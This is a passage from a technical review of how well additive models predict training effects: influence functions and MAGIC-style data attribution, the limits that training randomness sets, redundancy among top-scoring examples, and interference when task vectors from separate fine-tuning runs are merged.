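$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i\Big]_{j=1}^{m},\ \big[f(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The reported figure is usually an average over test examples. Unlike the pooled correlation above, it gives no credit for knowing which test examples are easy. It also ignores errors of scale, and it covers only random subsets of one size.

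For large networks, $H$ is too big to invert, so practical influence methods approximate the inverse, and their LDS has been low. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the inverse. It treats each example's weight in the training loss as an input to the whole training run, then works backwards through every training step to find the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each weight. The prediction for a subset is still a sum of these derivatives.

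With a random 1% of the training data dropped, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also adds up one score per example, so most of the error in earlier methods came from poor estimates of the scores. However, the comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the test used one particular training run, whereas the earlier methods try to predict the average over runs.

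Even when the derivatives are exact, the sums are not exact for larger changes to the training data. MAGIC's LDS falls as more data is dropped, and Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to curvature. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the decline at two fractions of data dropped. Their language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories.

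| Scores | Network | LDS, 1% dropped | LDS, 5% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| MAGIC | Language model, stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, a fifth of the backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.454 | 0.371 |
| SPELL, a fifth of the backward passes | Language model, stories | 0.545 | 0.549 |

If rank and linear correlations are close, an LDS of 0.778 means the sum accounts for about 60% of the variation between subsets for the image classifier with 5% of the training data dropped. A regression fitted to 5% removals might do better, since the best scores depend on how much data is removed. The language model doesn't show this decline. It started from a pretrained checkpoint, and a short fine-tuning run probably moves the weights too little for curvature to matter. Its scores cover only the fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether the effects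 of pretraining examples add up as well.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. SPELL uses fewer passes by running each one on a weighted combination of test outputs, then reconstructs the individual scores. Its lower LDS in the table therefore comes from estimation error, since its scores are added in the same way as MAGIC's.

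Chen and colleagues also found that scores can be accurate overall and still predict poorly. With the same budget on CIFAR-10, their other method, MAGE, reconstructed the full table of scores with a relative error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL. But MAGE's LDS was 0.343, lower than SPELL's 0.454. The two measures can disagree because test examples with very large scores dominate the total error, whereas the LDS counts every test example equally.

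MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

### Randomness in training

Two networks trained on the same data differ because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Let $f(S)$ be the output of one such network and $\hat f(S)$ any prediction that depends only on the subset. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

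$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]\big)^2+\text{Var}[f(S)]$$

The second part is the same for every predictor, however many interactions it includes. It also limits the correlation. If the choice of subset causes a variance of $V_D$ in the output, training randomness causes $V_T$, and a researcher averages $R$ networks per subset, the highest possible correlation is

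$$\sqrt{\frac{V_D}{V_D+V_T/R}}$$

When the choice of training data and the randomness of training contribute equal variance to the output ($V_D = V_T$), a perfect predictor of the average output has a correlation of 0.71 with single networks and 0.995 with averages of 100. These limits are lower when fewer examples are removed, because the output changes less while the randomness stays the same. If $V_D$ is a tenth of $V_T$, the highest possible correlation with single networks is 0.30. A low linear datamodeling score (LDS) is therefore poor evidence that examples interact unless the study also reports how much the output varies between runs on identical data.

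MAGIC avoids this limit by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so the output depends only on how the training examples are weighted. Its 0.96 applies to predicting how this particular run would have gone with different data. Someone deciding what to leave out of the next training run, which will have its own random start, needs the average effect instead. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several starts would estimate that effect but take several times as much compute.

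Randomness also affects the scores themselves. Deng, Zhang and colleagues describe how gradient-based scores depend on the network's random start and become more accurate when averaged over tens of independently trained networks. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), they got similar accuracy with up to 80% less training time by training a few networks and making variants of them, either by switching off random units or by brief fine-tuning. Averaging improves the estimate of the expected effect but can't predict how any one run will deviate from it.

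### Do scores from small networks carry over?

Computing scores for the largest networks often takes too much compute, so developers compute them on a small network and assume the large one responds in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption with image classifiers of different widths. They scored the training examples on each network with TRAK, a fast approximation to influence functions, and measured how well sums of these scores predicted the largest network's loss. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 when the scores came from the largest network and never fell below 0.19, even when they came from one a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the scores came from even smaller networks.

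The scores got only slightly worse, but they were already poor. With an LDS of 0.21, the sums explain only about 4% of the variation between subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to weak estimation methods and training randomness, and they caution that more accurate scores might not carry over as well.

Their evidence on language models concerns whole training sets, not sums of scores. They trained models of several sizes on ten sources or selections of text and checked whether the same training sets produced low losses at each size. The losses of a model trained with 175 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter reference generally agreed with the reference model's losses, even on some tasks where the small model's accuracy was no better than chance. With 370 times less compute, agreement remained high on four of six test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets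 of factual questions. A small model can thus indicate which training set is better, but these results don't establish that the effects of single documents add up in the large model.

### Groups of similar examples

The LDS tests only random subsets, but people usually ask about coherent groups, such as everything from one website or one annotator. Koh and colleagues knew of no earlier tests of influence functions on large groups. To try to make the estimates fail, they built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The examples in each group shared a feature, clustered together, all had large positive influence, all had large negative influence, or were chosen at random for comparison.

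The predicted effects were usually too small, but they still ranked the groups almost correctly. In a test on a sixth dataset, where each group was the sentences written by one crowdworker, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.77 to 0.86. All these models were logistic regressions, whose training loss has a single minimum.

An estimate can be much too small, as a simple example shows. Suppose that only two training examples, near-copies of each other, affect a weight $\theta$, and that the prediction on a test input equals $\theta$. Each copy adds $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ to the training loss, and regularisation adds $0.05\,\theta^2$, which pulls the weight towards zero. Training on $c$ copies gives $\theta=c/(c+0.1)$.

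| Copies removed | Prediction after retraining | True drop | Drop estimated by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | – | – |
| Either one | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0 | 0.952 | 0.045 |

Removing either copy alone barely changes the prediction, because the other copy keeps the weight nearly the same. Removing both reduces the prediction to zero, a drop of 0.95. The true effects of removing each copy alone sum to 0.087, which is 11 times too small, and the influence estimate is 21 times too small. The change in curvature explains the entire factor of 21. The two copies' gradients sum to 0.095 in magnitude, and the influence function divides this by 2.1, the curvature with both copies present. With both removed, the curvature is only 0.1, and dividing by that instead gives the true drop.

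A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data makes the opposite error. It scores each copy at the average of its effect when the other copy is present and its effect when the other is absent, which is $(0.043+0.909)/2=0.476$. These scores sum to the correct joint drop but overstate the effect of removing one copy by a factor of 11, and no other pair of scores would get both right.

Stronger regularisation reduces the discrepancy. If the regularisation term is $\theta^2$ instead of $0.05\,\theta^2$, removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.167, from 0.5 to 0.333, and removing both lowers it to 0. The two single effects then sum to 0.333, and the joint effect is 0.5. Koh and colleagues likewise found higher correlations with stronger regularisation.

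### When the ranking fails too

An estimate that is always 21 times too small would still rank groups perfectly. The ranking fails when the factor differs between groups. Koh and colleagues prove that when a group consists of $k$ copies of one example, the Newton approximation is the influence estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-k\,h}$$

where $h$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that one copy supplies. The factor is large if few examples pointing in that direction remain after the removal. Each copy in the table has $h=1/2.1$, which gives 21. For two members of a cluster of 100 copies with the same regularisation, it is only 1.02. If the estimated effect of removing those two were 0.1, their true effect would be about 0.102. Influence functions would then rank that pair above the isolated pair, with its estimate of 0.045, although removing the isolated pair has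 nine times the effect.

Influence estimates can be less accurate for groups made of different examples. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the influence estimate and the Newton approximation have opposite signs, and they showed that the estimate can be zero even when the effect is large. Their theory therefore allows much worse rankings than they observed, and they don't know what property of real datasets prevents such rankings.

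A sum can also be small because large effects within the group cancel. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) measured how widely the influence scores vary within a group. Across random groups containing 1% of the training data, the estimates tended to have larger errors for groups with more varied scores. This held for a logistic regression, a small MLP and a ResNet-9. The errors were measured against a substitute for full retraining, which starts from the trained network, removes the group's loss terms, and penalises changes to the weights and to the outputs on the training data.

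The sums already ranked these random groups well, and most of the remaining error was in the size of the estimated effects. Choi and colleagues multiplied each group's estimate by a factor computed from the group's own curvature, which improved the explained variance for all three networks. They then split each group into two clusters with separate factors. With 30% of the data removed, this split raised the median explained variance for the logistic regression from 0.891 to 0.945. For ResNet-9, with 1% removed, it raised the median from 0.965 to 0.975. The corrected estimates are no longer additive, because an example's contribution depends on the rest of its group.

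### A term for each pair

Heo and colleagues keep the influence function's estimate of how the weights shift but stop treating the test loss as linear. Write $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ for the shift associated with example $i$ (before dividing by $N$), and $H_\phi$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. Their estimate for removing a group $A$ is

$$\hat D(A)=\frac1N\sum_{i\in A}\nabla\phi^\top u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in A}\kappa(i,j),\qquad \kappa(i,j)=u_i^\top H_\phi\,u_j$$

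The first term is the standard sum. In the second, the terms with $i=j$ correct the effects of individual examples, and each pair of different examples contributes an interaction of $\kappa(i,j)/N^2$. This interaction is positive if the two examples shift the weights in directions that affect the test loss similarly.

For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a rule for the sign:

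$$\kappa(i,j)=(\sigma_i-y_i)(\sigma_j-y_j)\,\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $\sigma_i$ is the model's predicted probability of label 1. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, in a geometry that depends on the curvature of the training and test losses. If two inputs have predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and a similarity of 1, $\kappa$ is $(-0.3)(-0.4)=0.12$ when both labels are 1, and $(-0.3)(0.6)=-0.18$ when the first label is 1 and the second is 0.

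Similar examples with the same label are redundant, and removing both raises the test loss by more than the sum of their estimated individual effects. Similar examples with different labels complement each other, because the model learns the boundary between the classes from the two together. In networks trained on three image datasets, average $\kappa$ was lowest between different classes that look alike and highest within a single class.

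Heo and colleagues tested the estimate against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They built the removed groups from similar examples. The standard sum ranked the groups well on the digits, but on the hardest combinations its rank correlation was close to zero. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six comparisons and improved on the standard sum by up to 0.67. The good rankings that Koh and colleagues found for coherent groups therefore don't extend to every network.

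The pairwise term uses the influence function's estimate of the weight shift, which is 21 times too small in the example with two near-copies. If the test loss is $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, removing both copies raises it by 0.499, but the standard sum predicts an increase of 0.0022 and the pairwise estimate predicts 0.0032. When the measured quantity is the prediction $\theta$ itself, $H_\phi$ is zero, so the term is zero too.

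A second-order expansion of the weight shift raises the predicted drop in $\theta$ only from 0.045 to 0.089, while the true drop is 0.952. Basu and co-authors proposed a correction of this kind, but when Heo and colleagues added it to their own estimate, the correlation either barely changed or fell substantially. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's trained weights may not vary smoothly with the data weights, which makes such an expansion unstable.

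### Why the top-scoring examples are the hardest case

Developers often choose training data by scoring a large pool of candidates and training on the $k$ examples with the best scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that maximizing an additive score always selects these $k$ examples, because the highest individual scores give the highest sum. With such a score, a second copy of an excellent example counts as much as the first.

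Suppose training starts without either of the two near-copies discussed earlier. Adding one raises the prediction by 0.909, and then adding the other raises it by only 0.043 more. If a third, unrelated example would add 0.5, the best pair to add is one copy and the third example, which together raise the prediction by 1.409. Someone who chose the pair by summing individual gains would instead add both copies, expecting a gain of 1.818 but getting 0.952.

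Top-scoring examples tend to score highly for the same reason, so their interactions mostly have the same sign and accumulate instead of cancelling. Choosing the top scorers also favours examples whose scores are too high by chance, so the sum of their scores overestimates their combined effect even without interactions.

Redundancy is less of a problem when the goal is to find examples to remove. Removing redundant examples together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, so a set that an additive model predicts will do enough damage usually does. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues used the highest datamodel scores to find training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the test image. They enlarged each set by 20% to be safe, and retraining confirmed the error for over 90% of the test images. For about half of the test images, removing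 only around 0.4% of the training set was enough, and the search could have missed smaller sets.

To select data for training, Heo and colleagues add one example at a time. If $A$ is the set chosen so far, the next example is the one that minimises

$$-\frac1N\nabla\phi^\top u_i+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\in A}\kappa(i,j)+\frac{1}{2N^2}\kappa(i,i)$$

The first term rewards an example that lowers the target loss by itself. The second penalises overlap with the examples already chosen, so the second of two near-copies scores much lower once the first is chosen. In a test on handwritten digits, small sets chosen by standard influence covered only a few of the ten digits, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random sets. Sets chosen with the pairwise term covered the digits about as evenly as random sets did.

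The same failure occurred in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment described earlier, in which the researchers chose 13,534 fine-tuning examples separately for each of seven tasks. The table gives the average over all seven tasks and the results on three of them, in per cent:

| Selection | Average | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 75.8 |
| Standard influence, top scores | 57.3 | 19.4 | 48.7 | 76.9 |
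| Influence with the pairwise term | 66.9 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 79.9 |

Standard influence selection scored below random selection on six of the seven tasks, though on two of those the gap was under half a point. The mathematics test GSM8K accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the average. The pairwise version beat random selection on every task, but it wasn't always the best method. On GSM8K, two methods that pick the examples most similar to the target task reached about 58%.

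Tailor and colleagues replace the sum with a measure of information. They score a set of training examples by how much uncertainty about the test prediction would increase without it. In practice, they approximate this by how much the set alone would reduce that uncertainty. Suppose that, in their Gaussian approximation of the network, $c$ training examples are copies of the test input, the test prediction has a variance of 1 before training, and each label has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. The copies then provide $\frac12\ln(1+c/\sigma^2)$ nats of information.

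With little noise ($\sigma^2=0.1$), one copy of an example provides 1.20 nats of information and two provide 1.52, so the second is largely redundant. With a lot of noise ($\sigma^2=100$), one provides 0.0050 and two provide 0.0099, which is almost exactly additive. Tailor and colleagues prove more generally that the score of any set approaches a sum over its members as the noise grows. The redundancy between two examples therefore depends on how much uncertainty remains after seeing one of them, as well as on how similar they are.

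## When do weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs add up?

Data attribution predicts how a network would have turned out with different training data. Model merging starts from networks that developers have already trained. A developer fine-tunes several copies of one base network, each on its own task, and adds the resulting weight changes back to the base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* calls this task arithmetic. If $\theta_0$ is the base weights and $\tau_t$ is the task vector for task $t$, the merged network has weights

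$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\,\tau_t$$

Adding a single vector with a coefficient $\alpha_t$ of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned network. The weights add by definition, but the behaviours might not, because each layer's new weights act on activations that earlier layers' new weights have already changed.

A negative coefficient subtracts a task vector. In the original experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the base network's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size.

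### From two tasks to eight

The main tests of addition used CLIP, a family of networks that classify images by matching them to text labels. The eight tasks included classifying handwritten digits, traffic signs, car models and satellite photographs. For each task, the researchers divided the merged network's accuracy by that of the specialist, the copy fine-tuned on that task alone. Networks that combined two tasks kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best network that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

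The decline is steeper in smaller networks. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) merged the same eight tasks and kept 88.8% of specialist accuracy in the largest of three CLIP networks but only 76.5% in the smallest. The 76.5% overstates how much of the fine-tuning gain survived, because the smallest network already classified 48.4% of the images correctly before any fine-tuning. Merging raised this to 71.4%, compared with about 90% for the specialists, so the merged network kept only about 55% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning.

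These figures don't test an additive model directly, because accuracy can stay the same even when the logits differ from the sum. The researchers also tuned the coefficient on held-out data, and the best value is typically below 1, so the merged network usually contains a scaled-down version of each task vector.

### Disentangled, additive and accurate

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a condition under which task arithmetic would work perfectly, which they call weight disentanglement. Suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the merged network's output on input $x$, and $\mathcal D_i$ for the set of inputs that belong to task $i$. The condition is then

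$$f(x;\theta)=f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i)\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal D_i$$

On inputs that belong to no task, the merged network must give the same output as the base network.

When the input is a photograph of a car, the merged network must behave exactly as if the developer had added only the car vector. The effect of that vector can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

Disentanglement is stricter than additivity. In a disentangled network, only the car vector has an effect on a car photograph, so the effects trivially add. But effects can also add when none of them is zero. The table shows four ways a digit vector and a car vector might change the margin of the right label on an image of a digit. The margin starts at zero, and the answer is right if the margin ends above zero.

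| Digit vector alone | Car vector alone | Both | Disentangled? | Additive? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +4 | −1 | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| +4 | −5 | −1 | No | Yes | No |
| +4 | −1 | +1 | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, an additive model perfectly predicts the merged network's output, which is wrong. In the fourth, the sum is off by 2, but the answer is still right. Researchers use "interference" for both off-task effects, such as the car vector's −5, and interactions, such as the missing 2 in the last row, although the two need different evidence.

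To measure departures from disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare the label that the merged network predicts with the label from the single-task network:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\in\mathcal D_t}\big[\text{the two labels differ}\big]$$

This disentanglement error was low close to the base weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. Very close to the base weights, low error is partly automatic, because neither network has moved far enough to change many labels. The error also doesn't count off-task effects too small to change a label, so it would be zero for the second and fourth rows of the table.

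### Why linearised fine-tuning helps

One way to guarantee additivity is to replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the base weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\,\theta_0+\tau)=f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient depends on the input but not on $\tau$, so the effects of task vectors add exactly. Earlier researchers had suggested that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights so little that this expansion already describes the network, which would explain why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by inserting ordinary task vectors into the linearised network, and they also fine-tuned the linearised network itself. The table gives accuracy after merging all eight tasks, with the share of specialist accuracy in brackets.

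| Task vectors and network | Smallest CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors, ordinary network | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary vectors, linearised network | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Vectors trained in the linearised network | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

Inserting task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearised network lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points, so ordinary task arithmetic relies on nonlinear effects that the linearised network leaves out. Fine-tuning the linearised network gave the best merges, because training could then find vectors that work without those effects.

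The last row also shows that linearity isn't enough to preserve the specialists' accuracy. The smallest merged network still lost 14.6% of it. The linearised network's outputs add exactly, so interactions can't explain this loss. The remaining causes are off-task effects and the shared coefficient, which weakens every task vector when a developer lowers it to limit those effects.

In a linearised network, the vector for task $s$ leaves an input $x$ from another task alone only if

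$$\tau_s^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0$$

Gradient descent builds $\tau_s$ from the gradients on task $s$'s training inputs, so the off-task effect is a weighted sum of products between those gradients and the gradient on $x$. This effect is small if the base network uses different weights to process digits and cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found no disentanglement in randomly initialised networks, which suggests that pre-training produces this separation.

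### What orthogonal task vectors add

Task vectors from different tasks are usually almost orthogonal, meaning that their cosine similarity is close to zero. This doesn't guarantee the condition above, which concerns the angle between one task's vector and another task's gradients. For example, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but on an input whose gradient is (1, 1), each changes the output by 1.

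Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, connect the two conditions with an assumption. They prove that a linearised network is disentangled if different tasks rely on separate internal features, but point out that real tasks often share features, which breaks the guarantee. They then argue that the gradient on a typical input from task $t$ points roughly along $\tau_t$. If so, the size of task $s$'s off-task effect is roughly

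$$\|\tau_s\|\;\|\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\|\;|\cos\angle(\tau_s,\tau_t)|$$

The OrthoReg training penalty pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal and of unit length. This limits the length of the task vector. The OrthoReg paper argues that the penalty also makes vectors from separate runs likely to be orthogonal, even though no run uses another task's data.

With OrthoReg, merged accuracy in the smallest CLIP network rose from 70.3% to 73.4%. As a share of the specialists' accuracy, it rose from 77.6% to 93.9%, mainly because the specialists got worse. Dividing merged accuracy by the share implies that their accuracy fell from roughly 91% to 78%. A share near 100% is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement unless the specialists are as accurate as before.

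The most recent theory works with gradients directly. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, define the interference of a task vector on a distribution $P$ of inputs as its mean squared effect on the linearised output:

$$\mathcal I(\tau\mid P)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\|J(x)^\top\tau\|^2\big]=\tau^\top A_P\,\tau,\qquad A_P=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[J(x)J(x)^\top\big]$$

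where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. A linearised network is disentangled if and only if each vector's effect is zero on every other task's inputs. A developer who lacks the other tasks' data can measure interference on a public dataset $Q$ instead. If $A_P$ exceeds $a A_Q$ by at most $b$ in every direction of weight space, then

$$\mathcal I(\tau\mid P)\;\le\; a\,\mathcal I(\tau\mid Q)+b\,\|\tau\|^2$$

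Penalising interference on $Q$ during fine-tuning therefore protects unseen tasks to the extent that the same weights matter for $Q$ and for those tasks. With ImageNet as the public dataset, the merged models were almost as accurate as those from a method that uses the other tasks' data. The exact condition applies only to linearised networks. For ordinary fine-tuning, the theory only bounds how far different versions of the penalty drift from their linearised behaviour, so ordinary merges still need testing.

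*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) combined linearised fine-tuning with a curvature-based penalty. Most of the remaining disentanglement error occurred where a weight change was multiplied by a coefficient above 1.

### Longer updates and less confident specialists

Short fine-tuning runs are the easiest to merge. After a single step of gradient descent on all of a task's data, the task vector is the negative gradient of the task's loss at the base weights, times the learning rate. The sum of several such vectors is exactly the update from one step on all the tasks together. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) uses this link between task vectors and gradients to explain why task arithmetic works and what limits it. In longer runs, each fine-tuned copy of the model computes its later gradients at different weights, so the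 sum of the task vectors need not resemble the update from joint training.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, tested the effect of longer updates by fine-tuning one of the eight CLIP tasks with a learning rate ten times higher than the rest. This made its task vector five to seven times as long. In a separate test, they trained every specialist with label smoothing, which teaches a network to be less than certain of the right label. The table shows the share of specialist accuracy that plain task arithmetic kept:

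| Fine-tuning of the specialists | Smallest CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 89.3% |
| One task with a much longer vector | 71.8% | 84.2% |
| All tasks with label smoothing | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Yoshida and colleagues explain the damage from the long vector by the direction of the sum. If one vector is six times as long as an orthogonal one, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the long vector and only 0.16 with the short one. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a linearised network the short vector keeps its full effect on its own task whatever else the developer adds. The harm there would come from the long vector's off-task effect, which grows in proportion to its length, and from lowering the shared coefficient to contain that effect.

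Label smoothing did more damage, although it barely changed the specialists' own accuracy (89.8%, versus 89.9% without it). In the smallest network, merged accuracy fell to 51.0%, hardly better than the base network's 47.3%. This is plausibly because smoothing leaves smaller margins. An off-task effect of −3 makes an answer wrong if its margin is 2, but not if its margin is 6. The effects could add perfectly in both cases, so the drop in accuracy is poor evidence that they interact. Retraining the specialists to be more confident before merging raised the share from 58.3% to 72.2%.

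### More tasks and overlapping tasks

When a developer merges two tasks, one off-task vector acts on each input, and when they merge eight, seven do. If all seven reduce the right label's margin by the same amount, their total effect is seven times that of one vector. If the effects are equally large but random in sign, the total is typically about 2.6 times as large as one. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) also describes interference as growing with the number of tasks. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the divergence between the merged network and each specialist, and proves that this divergence can reach zero only if the merge is disentangled.

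Tasks that use the same skills are less likely to have orthogonal vectors. In CLIP, the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs (some of which contain numbers) overlapped most with one another. Overlap can improve performance as well as harm it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* took models fine-tuned for four language tasks and searched 427 published networks for a vector to add to each. The best additions raised average performance from 78.1 to 78.6.

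Touayouch and colleagues define disentanglement for language models only when the tasks' inputs don't overlap, but real prompts can easily belong to more than one task. A request for malware is both a coding prompt and a safety prompt, so the definition doesn't settle which fine-tuned network the merged network should match. Researchers can still test additivity on any prompt by comparing the joint effect of the weight changes with the sum of their separate effects.

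### Measuring interaction on a grid of coefficients

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) made this comparison for language models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following and safety, each from three random starts, and rescaled the resulting task vectors to the same length.

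For each pair of vectors, they varied the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, which gives a 7 by 7 grid of merged networks. At each point they predicted the logits $\ell$ for the first token after the prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{add}}(\alpha,\beta)=\ell(\alpha,0)+\ell(0,\beta)-\ell(0,0)$$

This is the base network's logits plus the two single effects, measured at the same coefficients as the merge. A vector whose own effect levels off as its coefficient grows therefore doesn't count as interacting. Softmax turns the predicted logits into probabilities $p_{\text{add}}$. Zhu and colleagues compared these with the merged network's probabilities $p$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 nats for distributions with nothing in common. Their interaction ratio is

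$$R=\frac{\text{mean JSD}(p,\;p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean JSD}(p,\;p_{\text{base}})}$$

with both means taken over 60 prompts and the 36 grid points where both coefficients are above zero. The numerator is the error of the additive prediction, and the denominator is how far merging moved the network from the base.

| Prompts | $R$, code and maths | $R$, code and safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
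| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| Maths | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |

The same two merged networks differ by 6.0 points on code prompts but by 0.1 on maths prompts, so no single number describes how well two task vectors combine. The difference on code prompts also appeared in a 0.5-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning (4.4 points), in Qwen2.5-7B (9.5) and in Llama-3.1-8B (4.9).

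On maths prompts, the additive prediction's error was more than twice as large for code and safety (0.0055 nats) as for code and maths (0.0023 nats). The ratio's denominator also more than doubled, so the difference between the two pairs' ratios was near zero. When the researchers measured whole reference answers instead of the first token, they found a difference of 1.9 points on maths prompts too.

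For comparison, a random vector of the same length combined almost perfectly with each code vector, with a ratio of 0.1–0.5%. Two vectors trained on the same task from different random starts had the highest ratio of all, 9.3% on code prompts, although Zhu and colleagues had expected them to be nearly additive. Related vectors may interact more, but adding two versions of the same vector also moves the weights twice as far in one direction, and the network's response is not linear over that distance.

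### Predicting unseen pairs

Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted that each would give a higher ratio when paired with safety or instruction following than when paired with maths. Comparing the four pairs predicted to be high with the two predicted to be low gives eight comparisons. All eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt.

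This is a good sign but not strong statistical evidence. Only 12 distinct assignments of the original tasks to these predictions were possible, so even a perfect score has a $p$-value of 0.083. All eight predictions held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only four held on code prompts and three on maths prompts. For coding, the predictions were no better than chance at identifying which merge would be most additive.

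Simple properties of the weights predicted interactions only weakly. In a companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) found that the cosine similarity of the task vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the measured interaction across nine unseen pairs. Checking that task vectors are nearly orthogonal therefore can't replace running the merged network.

### The same prompts in three formats

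Zhu and colleagues then presented 60 public code prompts in different formats, including the instruction template that all the adapters were trained on. They also used ChatML, a chat format that Qwen supports but that was absent from the adapters' training.

| Format of the code prompts | Difference in $R$ between the two pairs |
|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 points |
| Template used in fine-tuning | 0.3 points |
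| Chat format not used in fine-tuning | 12.5 points |

Inside the training template, the difference almost disappeared. In the unfamiliar chat format it remained, and the estimate was even higher than without a template. The researchers had predicted that it would disappear in this format too. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether the template is familiar from fine-tuning, rather than on whether there is a template at all.

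They also compared the size of each pair's interaction in pass@1, the share of programming problems that a network solves on its first attempt. On one benchmark, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code and safety, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On another, the difference was −0.1 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4. The tests neither confirmed the difference nor ruled out a moderate one.

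### Did the interference vanish or was it hidden?

The companion study explains that the ratio fell inside the template because the template strengthened the adapters' own effects, which raised the denominator about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32 nats. The numerator, the absolute error of the additive prediction, was between 1 and 2.5 times as large with the template as without it. For example, an unchanged error of 0.002 nats would fall from 8% of the denominator to 0.6%.

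The measure therefore hid the interaction. Two other instruction templates raised the denominator by a factor of 11 to 35 and lowered the ratio in every case. A prefix of the same length with no instruction raised the numerator and denominator by similar factors, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop in the ratio.

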